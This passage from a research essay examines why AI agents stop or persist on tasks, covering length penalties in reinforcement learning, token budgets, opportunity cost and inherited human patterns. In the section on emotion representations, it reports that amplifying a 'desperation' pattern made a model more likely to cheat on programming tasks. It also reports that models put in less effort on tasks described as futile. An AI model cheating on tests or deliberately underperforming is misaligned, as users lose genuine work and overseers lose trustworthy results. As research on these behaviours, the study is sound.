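Here *p* is the probability of success and *Lₛ* is the average length of the successful runs. Discounting therefore acts like a penalty of 1 − γ per token that applies only to successful runs. A failed run gets zero reward whether it ends after a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. An agent trained this way has a reason to drop a poor approach while a better one remains, because delay reduces the reward for a later success, but it has no reason to stop if no approach can work.

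Ayoub and colleagues also prove that a mild discount need not reduce accuracy. If the model has a finite number of policies (ways of behaving) to choose from and γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest accuracy available, and its successful runs are the shortest of any policy that accurate. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the reasoning, and accuracy matched that of a model trained without it.

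This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who hold that any constant penalty on length lowers accuracy, but the two results rest on different assumptions. If accuracy varies smoothly with length, some small cut in length always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward for accuracy. With a finite number of policies, a small enough discount only breaks ties between equally accurate ones. With a heavier discount, the best policy can be a quick one that fails more often.

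### What each penalty implies for a doomed run

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of penalties for agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5 in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid described only in text.

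Each task had a budget, which the agent saw at the start and after every turn. In AppWorld the budget limited turns (which the paper calls steps), tokens or calls to the apps, and in BabyAI it limited turns. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and resource, using six budget sizes for each agent. They did not discount future rewards, so only the budget terms in the reward encouraged the agents to finish early.

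They compared eleven training objectives. One gave a reward of 1 for success and ignored the budget. The other ten combined success with the fraction of the budget spent. Their differences matter most when a run can no longer succeed. The table gives the reward for such a run under each of the ten and shows when an agent maximising that reward would stop.

| Objective | Reward for a failed run | When a doomed run should end |
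|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 0, and the run is cut off at the budget | No reason to stop |
| Gate | 0 at any length | No reason to stop |
| Exp-Mag | 0 at any length | No reason to stop |
| Gate-Neg | 0 within the budget, −1 beyond it | Before the budget runs out |
| Rate | 0 within the budget, then minus a learned price of up to 1 | Before the budget runs out |
| Linear-Mag | 0 within the budget, then falling to −0.5 at twice the budget | Before the budget runs out |
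| Sigmoid-Gate | 0 within the budget, then falling smoothly towards −1 | Before the budget runs out |
| Dual | 0 within the budget, then minus a learned price of up to 0.5 and a further amount that grows to 0.5 | Before the budget runs out |
| Linear-Cost | Falling from the first action, to −0.5 at the budget and −1 at twice the budget | As soon as it looks doomed |
| Sigmoid | About −0.12 at the start and −0.5 at the budget, then towards −1 | As soon as it looks doomed, though the pressure is weak at first |

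Gate rewards only success within the budget. Every failure earns zero, so an agent gains nothing by abandoning a doomed run, even long after the budget is gone. Gate-Neg changes the reward for overspending from 0 to −1, which gives the agent a reason to stop just before the limit. It gives no reason to stop sooner, because a failure after two turns earns the same as a failure on the last turn allowed. Once the agent has overspent, it has already lost the point and has no further reason to stop.

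Linear-Cost is the closest to the λ*L* term in the derivation. For a budget *B*, it subtracts a penalty of 1/(2*B*) per unit spent, up to twice the budget. With a stated budget of 10,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.00005 per token, and the best length on the curve above was 4,605 tokens, less than half the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.0005 per token, and the agent should give up at once. Penalizing the agent from its first action can therefore make it give up early, as well as prevent fruitless persistence.

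The training algorithm turns these rewards into behaviour by comparing eight attempts at the same task under the same budget. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose a task is impossible, and four attempts stop at half the budget while the other four run to one and a half times the budget. Under Gate, all eight earn zero, so none is above average and the agent learns nothing. Under Gate-Neg, the average is −0.5, so the short attempts are 0.5 above average and the long ones 0.5 below. Under Linear-Cost, the short attempts earn −0.25 and the long ones −0.75, which also favours stopping. Linear-Cost would also favour stopping after two turns over stopping after ten, whereas Gate-Neg would reward both equally.

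Some penalties have little to do with persistence. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, trained agents to repair software with a penalty that reached −0.5 when a single response exceeded 2,048 tokens, and another of −0.5 for tool errors. They capped the combined penalty at −0.25 per turn. An agent trained this way has a reason to keep each response short and avoid failed commands, but it can repeat the same steps without progress over many short turns and receive little or no penalty.

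### What the trained agents did

Telling a model its budget was not enough to keep the model within it. With a budget of 36 turns in AppWorld, the untrained 9B model completed 37% of tasks within the budget and the untrained 4B model 19%. Under token budgets, the 9B model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on success alone helped, but the resulting 9B agent used about the same amount whatever budget Lamb and colleagues stated.

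Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards generally used more turns and tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder. The number of calls they made to the apps depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the budget. Agents trained under Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever the budget.

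Lamb and colleagues ranked the ten rewards by their average gap from the best reward at each budget, counting only successes within the budget. Dual had the smallest gap, at 2.92 percentage points, followed by Gate (3.33), Linear-Cost (3.75) and Sigmoid-Gate (3.82). Sigmoid-Gate won outright most often, at 20.1% of budgets. Gate-Neg generally kept to the budget best but had a gap of 6.00 points, probably because its agents became too cautious near the limit. Linear-Mag had the largest gap, at 14.01 points.

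The small differences in this ranking mean little because most of the results come from a single training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one Linear-Mag experiment, the three runs differed by about ten points at medium budgets.

Gate-Neg's results fit the view that the penalty in training becomes the agent's cost, since a harsher penalty for overspending produced agents that overspent less and also solved fewer tasks. But the results for Trunc and Gate show that the penalty is not the whole explanation. Both gave a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 for anything else, yet Trunc's gap (7.56 points) was more than twice Gate's. Trunc stopped training runs at the limit, so its agents never practised past it. Gate let runs continue, and when one attempt overspent and another attempt at the same task succeeded within the budget, the algorithm made every action in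 the overspending attempt less likely.

When Gate's agents overspent, they also did so by comparatively little, although their reward gave them no reason to limit the excess. An agent often can't tell which runs will fail, so a tendency to finish promptly, learned on tasks it could solve, probably carried over to tasks it couldn't. The reward for a failed run therefore predicts what an ideal learner would do, but real agents may stop sooner. Giving agents impossible tasks would have tested this directly, but Lamb and colleagues did not do so.

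### A limit without a price

Some developers limit the length of a model's reasoning without penalizing it. When a model reasons for too long in training, Khatri and colleagues insert a phrase that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. If a limit alone taught models to stay within a budget, penalties might be unnecessary.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems. They gave each problem a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and a matching instruction, ranging from a demand for an immediate answer to an assurance that there was plenty of time. They trained three copies of the model Qwen3-8B. The first earned rewards only for correct answers within the budget, while the other two earned rewards for any correct answer. The overall limit during training was 8,000 tokens for the first two copies and 16,000 for the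 third. In the final test on 1,000 new problems, each copy could use up to 32,768 tokens.

| Training | Correct within a 1,000-token budget | Correct at any length, same problems | Average tokens, tightest to loosest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 7,554 to 8,977 |
| Correctness only, limit of 16,000 | 4% | 78% | 5,120 to 5,599 |
| Correctness only, limit of 8,000 | 28% | 79% | 1,892 to 2,413 |
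| Correctness within the budget | 73% | 77% | 421 to 1,409 |

The token averages in the last row come from the paper's discussion, but its full results give 472 and 1,124 instead. By either set of figures, the model trained with the budget in its reward more than doubled its average answer length between the tightest budget and the loosest. The model with the same limit but no budget term in its reward lengthened its answers by only about a quarter, although the budget grew eightfold.

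The lower limit did make answers much shorter. A model that reaches the limit before it answers gets no reward, so the limit acts like Gate with a single fixed, unstated budget. A cost can therefore arise in training even when the developer doesn't set one. But this cost doesn't vary with the user's instructions, because nothing in training made them matter. At the 8,000-token budget, where a general tendency to be brief is enough, the two models did about equally well (80% for the limit alone and 78% with the budget in the reward). Training with the budget in the reward lowered accuracy somewhat, at least at the 2,000-token budget, where that model answered 69% of problems correctly and the other answered 77%.

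Li and colleagues show what can happen when thinking takes no time in training, using a small learning program rather than a language model. The program chose among five levels of deliberation before acting, and the higher levels were slower but more accurate. Trained this way, it chose the slowest level 94% of the time, and in a test with real deadlines it missed 79% of them. A second program, trained with the deadlines in force, chose the slowest level 21% of the time and missed none.

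### Habits and costs

A penalty in training may leave only a habit. The finished agent receives no reward or penalty, so nothing in its situation corresponds to λ. The human theory distinguishes habit from control. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, people use control to reach outcomes that their habitual responses would not achieve. An agent that writes briefly because brevity earned more reward in training may not be weighing costs, just as a driver who keeps to the correct side of the road is not weighing the fine.

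A habit of stopping after a certain number of turns, unlike a cost, would fail as soon as the budget or the task changed. Lamb and colleagues tested both changes. They trained the 9B agents on budgets of 10 to 29 turns and tested them on budgets of 4 to 36. They also tried 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps, and 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. In each case, agents trained with the better budget-based rewards generally succeeded within the budget more often, and exceeded it less often, than untrained agents or those trained on success alone.

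This is good evidence against a fixed habit, but a more flexible habit could explain the results. An agent might have learned to check how many turns remain and finish before they run out. Every test displayed the budget the same way, and Lamb and colleagues adapted ASTRA so that agents could keep writing Python. Their prompts also advised agents with a turn budget to combine several calls in one turn. This advice alone can't explain the results, since untrained models also received it and did badly, but it may have been necessary.

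Changing the stakes would show whether an agent is following a learned rule or weighing a cost at the time. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that rewards for good performance make people faster, while penalties for poor performance make them slower and more accurate. In Lamb and colleagues' training, success was always worth 1, so their agents never had a reason to put more effort into an important task. Telling these agents that a task matters ten times as much as usual should make them work longer if they weigh costs and benefits, but should not change when they quit if they learned only a rule about budgets.

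### What the view predicts

If training sets the cost, models trained under different penalties should quit at different points on the same task, even with the same prompt and budget. The clearest test would be to train copies of one model under different rewards and give them the same impossible task. The Linear-Cost copy should stop first, the Gate-Neg copy just before the budget runs out, and the Gate copy last. If all three stopped at the same point, either the view would be wrong or the penalties would be too weak to matter.

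Developers already train released models with different penalties. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from the training of Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If training sets the cost, the DeepSeek model should abandon hopeless work sooner than Kimi K3. Comparing the two would be weak evidence, though, because they differ in many other ways.

Some evidence suggests that training can outweigh instructions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned at length even when told to go straight to the answer. Models that had learned to reason by imitating examples consistently followed the same instruction.

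The cost should also apply only to what the developer limited or penalized in training. Lamb and colleagues did not count reasoning against turn budgets, so an agent trained on those budgets should limit its turns but not its reasoning within each turn. An agent trained on token budgets should cut its reasoning as well. Likewise, an agent penalized for tool errors in training may come to avoid tools.

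However, if every token had the same effort cost, tedious and creative tasks of equal length would have the same total effort cost. The stronger avoidance of long tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues found must therefore have another source.

A constant cost per turn also implies that an agent with three turns left should value a turn no more than an agent with thirty, provided that both have enough to finish. But the agent with three turns left has an additional reason to be careful, because it may later need a turn it wastes now.

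## The view that a limited budget creates opportunity cost

An agent cannot use a wasted turn for anything else. This is an opportunity cost, and on a third view it is the main cost an agent faces.

Defenders of this view must first answer Hagger's objection. An agent given one task gains nothing elsewhere by stopping, so under both the opportunity-cost model and the marginal value theorem, it has no reason to stop while the task might still yield something.

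Charnov's full version of the theorem offers a partial way out. As Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set it out, the animal's gain is net of the energy it spends searching:

$$g(T) = h(T) - E_s T$$

Here *h(T)* is the energy the animal has taken from the patch after time *T*, and *E_s* is the energy that searching uses per unit of time. An animal with nowhere else to go should still stop when *h′(T)* falls to *E_s*, because further searching would use more energy than it brings in. *E_s* is an effort cost, like the training penalty λ, so this reason to stop does not depend on opportunity cost.

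Supporters of the budget view can reply that opportunity cost still arises within a task. Most tasks have several parts, and a token used on one part is unavailable for the others.

### How a budget puts a price on tokens

Suppose a programming task has two independent parts: fixing a bug, worth 1 point, and speeding up a slow function, worth 0.5. Spending *x* tokens on either part succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*x*/20,000), and the agent has 60,000 tokens in all. If it spends *x* on the bug and *y* on the function, its expected score is

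$$\left(1 - e^{-x/20000}\right) + 0.5\left(1 - e^{-y/20000}\right), \qquad x + y = 60000$$

At the best split, the last token spent on the bug adds as much to the score as the last token spent on the function, since otherwise moving a token would raise the score. Setting the two slopes equal gives *x* − *y* = 20,000 ln 2, or about 13,900. The agent should therefore spend about 36,900 tokens on the bug and 23,100 on the function, for success rates of 84% and 68%.

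At that split, another thousand tokens would raise the expected score by about 0.008 points. This is the *shadow price* of tokens, the gain from one more unit of a limited resource. It is also the opportunity cost of spending a thousand tokens on the bug, because spending them on the function would have raised the expected score by about as much. The shadow price rises to about 0.017 if the budget is halved and falls to about 0.002 if it is doubled.

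Without the function, the agent should spend all 60,000 tokens on the bug, which gives it a 95% chance of success. A bigger budget would still help slightly, so the shadow price is above zero, but the opportunity cost is zero because unspent tokens are worth nothing. The operator can use the shadow price to decide whether to buy a bigger budget, but it gives the agent no reason to stop before the budget runs out.

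The split, like the formula for the best length, assumes that the agent cannot tell whether it has succeeded. An agent that can run tests should work on the bug until it is fixed and then turn to the function, which raises the expected score from 1.18 to 1.35. It should never abandon the bug for the function, because in this example each token has the same chance of success no matter how many have failed, and the bug is worth more. A limited budget therefore makes switching worthwhile only if the prospects of the current work also get worse.

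Failed attempts do lower the chance of future success if some work may be impossible. Suppose the bug and the function each have a 50% chance of being impossible, and the formula above applies only to a part that is possible. The agent should then switch to the function after spending about 22,000 tokens on the bug without fixing it. By then, the chance that the bug can be fixed has fallen to 25%, and 25% of the bug's 1 point equals 50% of the function's 0.5 points. If there were no function to switch to, the agent should spend the rest of the budget on the bug.

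Returns do not always diminish from the first token, as they do in this formula. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that short attempts by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at hard competition problems consistently failed. Beyond some threshold length, accuracy rose sharply before levelling off. They assign tokens to each problem by maximising

$$\phi(t) - \lambda t$$

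where φ(*t*) is the estimated usefulness of *t* tokens and λ is the shadow price. If no positive number of tokens makes this greater than zero, the problem gets none, which Wan and colleagues call "rational abandonment". An opportunity cost can thus make it sensible not to start a problem at all.

The expression has the same form as the reward Acc(*L*) − λ*L* used in training with a length penalty. But a developer sets the training penalty before the agent receives the user's task, whereas the shadow price depends on the budget and the other problems that draw on it.

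Two systems apply the same argument within a single task. In *PORA* (2026), a controller outside the language model sets a short or long reasoning allowance before each action, based on the history, the remaining budget and the number of decisions left. Long reasoning at an early step leaves less of the budget for later steps.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which different lines of inquiry into one question compete for a limited budget. The model scores each line's progress, and the software randomly picks the next one to extend, weighting each by its score raised to the power 1/*r*. The exponent depends on *r*, the fraction of the budget left in tokens or tool calls, whichever is scarcer. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the software picks the better one 67% of the time with a full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter left. On questions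 that require several searches, this method with a small budget outperformed parallel attempts with four times the resources. The selection rule can justify dropping a weak line of inquiry for a stronger one, but it gives no basis for dropping the question when every line is weak.

### Tokens, turns, context and time

Whether a limit creates an opportunity cost depends on whether the agent can exceed or renew it. The agent's ability to respond to that cost depends on what it knows about the limit.

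| Limit | Enforcement | What the agent sees | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Anthropic's task budget is advisory; operators can add a hard cap on each request | A running countdown | A new user message starts a fresh budget |
| Turns or actions | The harness can stop the agent at the limit | A count, if the harness reports one | Only if the operator raises the limit |
| Context window | Generation stops at the limit | A count, on some models | Summarising or deleting earlier text frees space |
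| Elapsed time | The operator can reject late work | Nothing, unless the agent has a clock | None |

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes a token budget that covers everything a Claude model does in response to one user message. The model receives a countdown that includes its reasoning, tool calls and the results it reads. In the page's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, and reading the command's output uses another 2,800. Reading therefore has an opportunity cost too, although text already in the conversation counts only once.

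The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it if stopping partway through an action would do more harm than finishing. It does not fit the theory neatly, because if the agent can exceed the budget without consequence, using tokens on one part of the task does not leave fewer for the others. There is then an opportunity cost only to the extent that the agent treats the budget as a limit. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so an experimenter cannot use this feature to make tokens scarce on a small task.

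Anthropic also gives some models a count of the space left in their context windows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive the total at the start and an update after every tool call. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 and later, do not receive these counts but accept task budgets. No model has both features. If an experiment compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5 under scarcity, differences in their behavior may therefore come partly from how each model is told what it has left.

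A summary can free space in the context window by replacing earlier text, so the opportunity cost of filling the window is roughly the value of the details lost in the summary. Summarizing does not refill a task budget, because Anthropic still counts the tokens used before the summary. However, if the developer's own software writes the summary and does not report how many tokens the agent has already used, the countdown restarts from the full total.

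An agent often faces several limits, each with its own shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, sets separate prices for tokens, interaction steps and the size of the network it retrieves. A limit the agent will not reach has a shadow price of zero. An agent with plenty of tokens but only two turns left should therefore think at length before each action. If it has many turns but few tokens, it should act quickly and learn from the results.

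Time differs from the other limits because it passes while the agent waits. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how waiting changes the value of thinking by giving models text adventure games with deadlines and adding delays to each action. With no delay, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one on the game *Detective* under deadlines of 50 to 120 seconds, because it wrote faster and could take more actions. With delays of about 50 seconds per action, the larger model did best in all four games. When tools are slow, thinking takes little time compared with acting, so the quality of each action matters more.

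Ma and colleagues also set deadlines on mathematics and science questions and gave the models a timer they could call. When the deadline was 75% of a model's usual time, Qwen3-8B finished 48% of problems in the MATH benchmark on time. GPT-5.1 finished 34% and checked the timer on only 8% of problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it every time and finished 75%. It also checked the timer on every problem from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but finished only a third of those on time. The Qwen models' reasoning grew only slightly longer when they had more time than usual.

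A version of Qwen3-8B that Ma and colleagues trained with deadlines finished 56% of the MATH problems on time and wrote longer reasoning when it had more time. In training, a correct answer earned more reward if the model used more of the allowed time, and a late answer earned nothing. The reward therefore encouraged the model to use more time up to the deadline, the opposite of the training penalties that Lamb and colleagues compared. This may be sensible for a single task, where leftover time has no use, but it would be a bad habit for an agent with other tasks waiting.

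### Artificial foragers

Artificial agents can learn to respond to a real alternative. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches. An agent earned reward while it stood in a patch, but the reward fell by about 1% with every step. Entering one patch restored the other, so an agent could always walk from a depleted patch to a fresh one.

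The trained agents left patches before exhausting them, after 122 steps on average. They stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches, as the marginal value theorem predicts. But they stayed an average of about 16 steps longer than the theorem's optimum. Wispinski and colleagues attribute much of this to discounting in training, since the next patch's reward comes later. The agents that gave more weight to future rewards overstayed less.

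Fonseca and colleagues ran a similar task in a two-dimensional world and compared learning methods. One agent, DreamerV2, learned to predict how its surroundings would change and used the predictions to plan. It left patches close to the optimal time but tended to stay slightly too long. Another agent, PPO, learned only which actions had led to reward, and it overstayed by far more. It stayed longest on the map where the patches were closest together, where it should have left soonest.

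Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict produces good timing. Their evidence is thin, since they compared one algorithm of each kind and tuned neither. Wispinski and colleagues' agents learned without a predictive model of the world and still adjusted to the distance between patches. Those agents trained for 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million in Fonseca and colleagues' study, so PPO, which also lacks a predictive model, may have needed more training.

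These agents were small networks trained from scratch on the foraging task, not language models. They received a reward at every step, and the patch's colour showed how much was left. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* points out that a forager isn't told the opportunity cost of its time and has to learn it from experience. A language-model agent usually meets a task once and receives no reward while it works, so it has little chance to learn what its time is worth elsewhere.

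### Language models with several problems and one budget

The closest tests on language models give them several problems at once. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget shared across all six. In one version, the model wrote a single long answer within a token limit. In the other, an agent used tools under a limit on actions and saw how many remained. Once they ran out, it could still submit answers but could take no more counted actions. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

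Wang, Ma and colleagues also ran each problem alone at various budgets to work out the best division of the shared budget for each model. In all but one of the 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget, the model solved fewer problems than that division would have allowed. With the tight token limit, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 out of six mathematics problems, while the best division would have given 3.94. This comparison is demanding because it uses success rates that the model could not have known. But under the looser token limit, at least three of the six main models also did worse than an equal split would have.

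The problems came in random order, but the models' token use depended on that order. In the version without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. Under the tight limit, the models used between 21% and 53% of the tokens on the first problem, when an equal share would be 17%. A model that considered how much those tokens could help on later problems would have no reason to favour whichever problem came first.

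Agents with tools could have changed strategy during a run, but many did not. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3, a model from Tencent, never made a substantive change of strategy in response to new evidence, while the other four models did so in 39% to 63% of runs. When GPT-5.5 missed a problem that it had enough budget to solve, the usual cause under the tight budget was that it had used its actions on other problems (66% of such misses). Under the looser budget, the usual cause was that it stopped after partial progress (55%).

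Requiring agents to try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them helped in some cases. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score under the tight budget from 2.60 to 4.10, but lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a brief attempt at a program returns useful feedback, such as a failed test, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle reveals little about whether more work would help.

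Planning in advance is also hard for models. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models which problems they would attempt from sets of about 30, in what order and with how many tokens. Each model's token budget was half of what it had previously used on the same problems. When the token allocations were only advisory, the plans averaged 0.10 on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches a plan made with full knowledge.

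When the allocations were binding, a problem earned a point only if its allocation covered the tokens it had previously needed, and the average score fell to −0.60. This doesn't quite show that the plans were worse than chance, because the random plans faced only the advisory rule. The allocations were still poor, since keeping the same problems in the same order but giving each one 20% more tokens than it had previously needed recovered 89% of the difference between the two scores.

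Both studies show that models divide a budget badly. Every problem was worth one point, so neither study shows whether the value of an alternative affects when a model leaves a problem. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept the values equal on purpose, so that a model could not tell from a high value that a problem was hard.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, had agents choose among 12 programming problems worth different numbers of points. The agents spent credits from a single budget on tokens, tests and hints, and in some experiments also on elapsed time. Harder problems were worth more points, so an agent that avoided a valuable problem may have done so only because it was hard.

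The results give a rough measure of a shadow price, the value of a little more budget. In one contest, Gemini-2.5-pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 8.3 points with 10 million credits, 13.2 with the standard 20 million, and about 13 with 40 million. At some point, extra credits stopped raising the score, so their shadow price fell to zero. An agent with more budget than it can use productively has no opportunity cost, even if other problems remain unsolved.

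Sometimes the alternative use of a budget comes later. In *AllocBench* (2026), an agent receives tasks one after another without knowing which kinds will recur. It can do each task by hand or use more tokens now to write a script, so that later tasks of that kind take fewer. If a script takes 5,000 extra tokens and saves 1,000 at each later use, it breaks even after five later uses. The decision to write it depends on how often the agent expects that kind of task to recur, much as a forager's decision to leave a patch depends on what it expects to find in others.

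### Whose opportunity cost it is

These experiments show one agent the whole queue and the whole budget, so that agent makes the decision that carries the opportunity cost. Many real systems instead divide the tasks among several agents. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite research finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week. If those agents share one quota, each token one agent uses is unavailable to the others. But an agent that sees only its own task has no information about the alternatives, so whoever manages the quota bears the opportunity cost.

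Wan and colleagues' allocator is a clear example of a cost computed outside the agent. A small separate model estimates how many tokens each problem needs. A search procedure then raises or lowers the shadow price until the problems' total demand matches the budget, and the allocator sets a token limit for each problem. When tokens were scarce, accuracy was up to three times that of an equal split. The language model that solves the problems is never given the price, and it never receives the "abandoned" problems. Similarly, the coordinator in *ZEBRA* (2026) divides a budget among the phases of a job so that every active phase would gain equally from one more unit.

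Coordination also uses up the budget. Zhou and colleagues ran groups of Codex agents with different strategies. The group that used as many parallel workers as possible finished quickly but scored only 3 points, because messages between the agents consumed much of the budget. A group that adjusted the number of workers to the remaining budget scored 8, as did a group that worked cautiously in sequence, though the sequential group took 300 minutes.

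A coordinator can tell an agent the opportunity cost of its tokens, for example that every thousand tokens it saves are worth 0.008 points on other tasks. The agent could then apply the marginal value theorem without knowing anything else about those tasks, by stopping when its next thousand tokens would add less than 0.008 points to its own. If the agent is given only a token limit, it knows when it must stop but not whether stopping earlier would help other tasks.

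### Varying the value of the alternative

An experimenter could test the view directly by keeping one task fixed and changing only the value of another. Researchers have varied the alternatives in experiments on people. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, participants chose between doing nothing and memory tasks of different difficulty, both online and in a laboratory, where they had fewer other things to do. The test could be cleaner with agents, because an experimenter can control every alternative available to them.

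The bug and the slow function could be used to test this view. An agent would have an enforced budget of 60,000 tokens for both tasks and could see its token count. Fixing the bug would always be worth 1 point, but it would be impossible, and the agent wouldn't know that. The function would be worth 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points, depending on the run. If the agent believed that each task had an even chance of being impossible, it should first leave the bug after about 39,000 tokens when the function is worth 0.25 points, 22,000 when it is worth 0.5, and 10,000 when it is worth 0.75. If a training penalty or a fixed habit sets the stopping point instead, the agent should leave at about the same time in every run.

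The agent might read a high value as a sign of difficulty, so the experimenter should assign the values at random and tell the agent so. Half of the runs should present the function first, because the order mattered so much in Wang, Ma and colleagues' results. Another set of runs should give each part its own budget of 30,000 tokens. The function's value should then not affect how much the agent works on the bug, because tokens saved on the bug could not be used on the function. If the agent still left the bug sooner when the function was worth more, it would be reacting to the points themselves rather than to an opportunity cost.

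An agent that ignored the function's value might be able to weigh an opportunity cost but not estimate one. A researcher could test this by stating the opportunity cost of a thousand tokens in the prompt. An agent that responds to the stated cost but not to the function has trouble only with the estimate.

In the runs where the function is worth nothing, the agent is in the same position as an agent with only one task. If the agent gives up on the bug in those runs while it still has tokens left, opportunity cost cannot be the reason.

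## The view that agents inherit human costs from human writing

On a fourth view, an agent abandons a task because a person in its place would. It learned from human writing when people quit, and it reproduces those patterns without having the tiredness, boredom or pride that cause them in people. This would explain why an agent might abandon its only task with plenty of tokens left, even though its developer never penalized length in training. Neither a training penalty nor a limited budget can explain that case.

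Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the general argument. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text written mostly by humans. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model predicts the message better if it has an internal representation of anger. Anthropic expects the same to hold for many other psychological and physiological states, which would presumably include fatigue. In post-training, developers teach the model to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. They specify traits such as honesty and avoiding harm, but they can't cover every situation. In situations they haven't covered, the model may fall back on what it learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

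Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue more generally in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions assistants that express distress when they get stuck, and a Claude model that promised to deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic probably did not train the model to make that promise on purpose.

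The instructions probably do not cover what to do after the ninth failed attempt. If they do not, the model has to continue a story about a worker who keeps failing, and in human writing such workers often lose heart or become stubborn.

Anthropic also looked for these human patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on stories about 171 emotions and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns came from pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly they activated. When the model compared pairs from a list of 64 activities, patterns for pleasant emotions predicted which activity it preferred. When the researchers strengthened one of these patterns while the model read an option, its preference for that option increased. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. Something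 the model learned from human text can therefore affect which task it prefers, as an effort cost would, but the preference experiment did not vary how much work the activities took.

The view can explain the stronger avoidance of long, tedious tasks that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found, which a constant cost per token could not. People find sorting words duller than inventing metaphors, and a model could have learned this from their writing.

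On this view, an agent could also imitate depletion. An agent whose context describes a sleepless night of work might give up as a tired person would. If so, deleting the description should restore its persistence at once.

### Reported motivation, choice and effort

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) compared what models report about their motivation with what the models do. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. The 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. Before each task, they asked the model to rate its motivation from 0 to 100. Asking twice gave similar ratings (a correlation of 0.88), and task category accounted for 68% of the variation.

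They collected the other measures in separate sessions, so a model could not see its earlier rating.

| Measure | How they obtained it | Agreement with reported motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Task choice | The model picked one of two tasks, for 1,500 pairs | All five models tended to pick the task they had rated higher |
| Judged effort | A language model rated the effort and engagement in each answer from 1 to 7 | Correlation of 0.31 |
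| Overall performance | The average of seven such ratings, including effort | Correlation of 0.33 |
| Length | The number of tokens in the answer | Correlation of 0.18 |

When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. Reported motivation had a weaker link with judged effort, with a correlation of 0.31, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in judged effort.

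The best evidence for inheritance comes from comparing models' reports of their motivation with people's expectations. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' reports correlated more strongly with the ratings for humans (0.47) than with those for AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of ratings did not correlate with each other. Models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of AI.

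Nahum and colleagues also added short messages to the tasks. Models strongly avoided tasks described as futile, and when they had to do one, they wrote less and the judge rated their effort lower. Frömer and colleagues found that people also try less when they believe effort won't help. But the models may simply have followed a hint, since the message included the statement that there was no point in trying hard.

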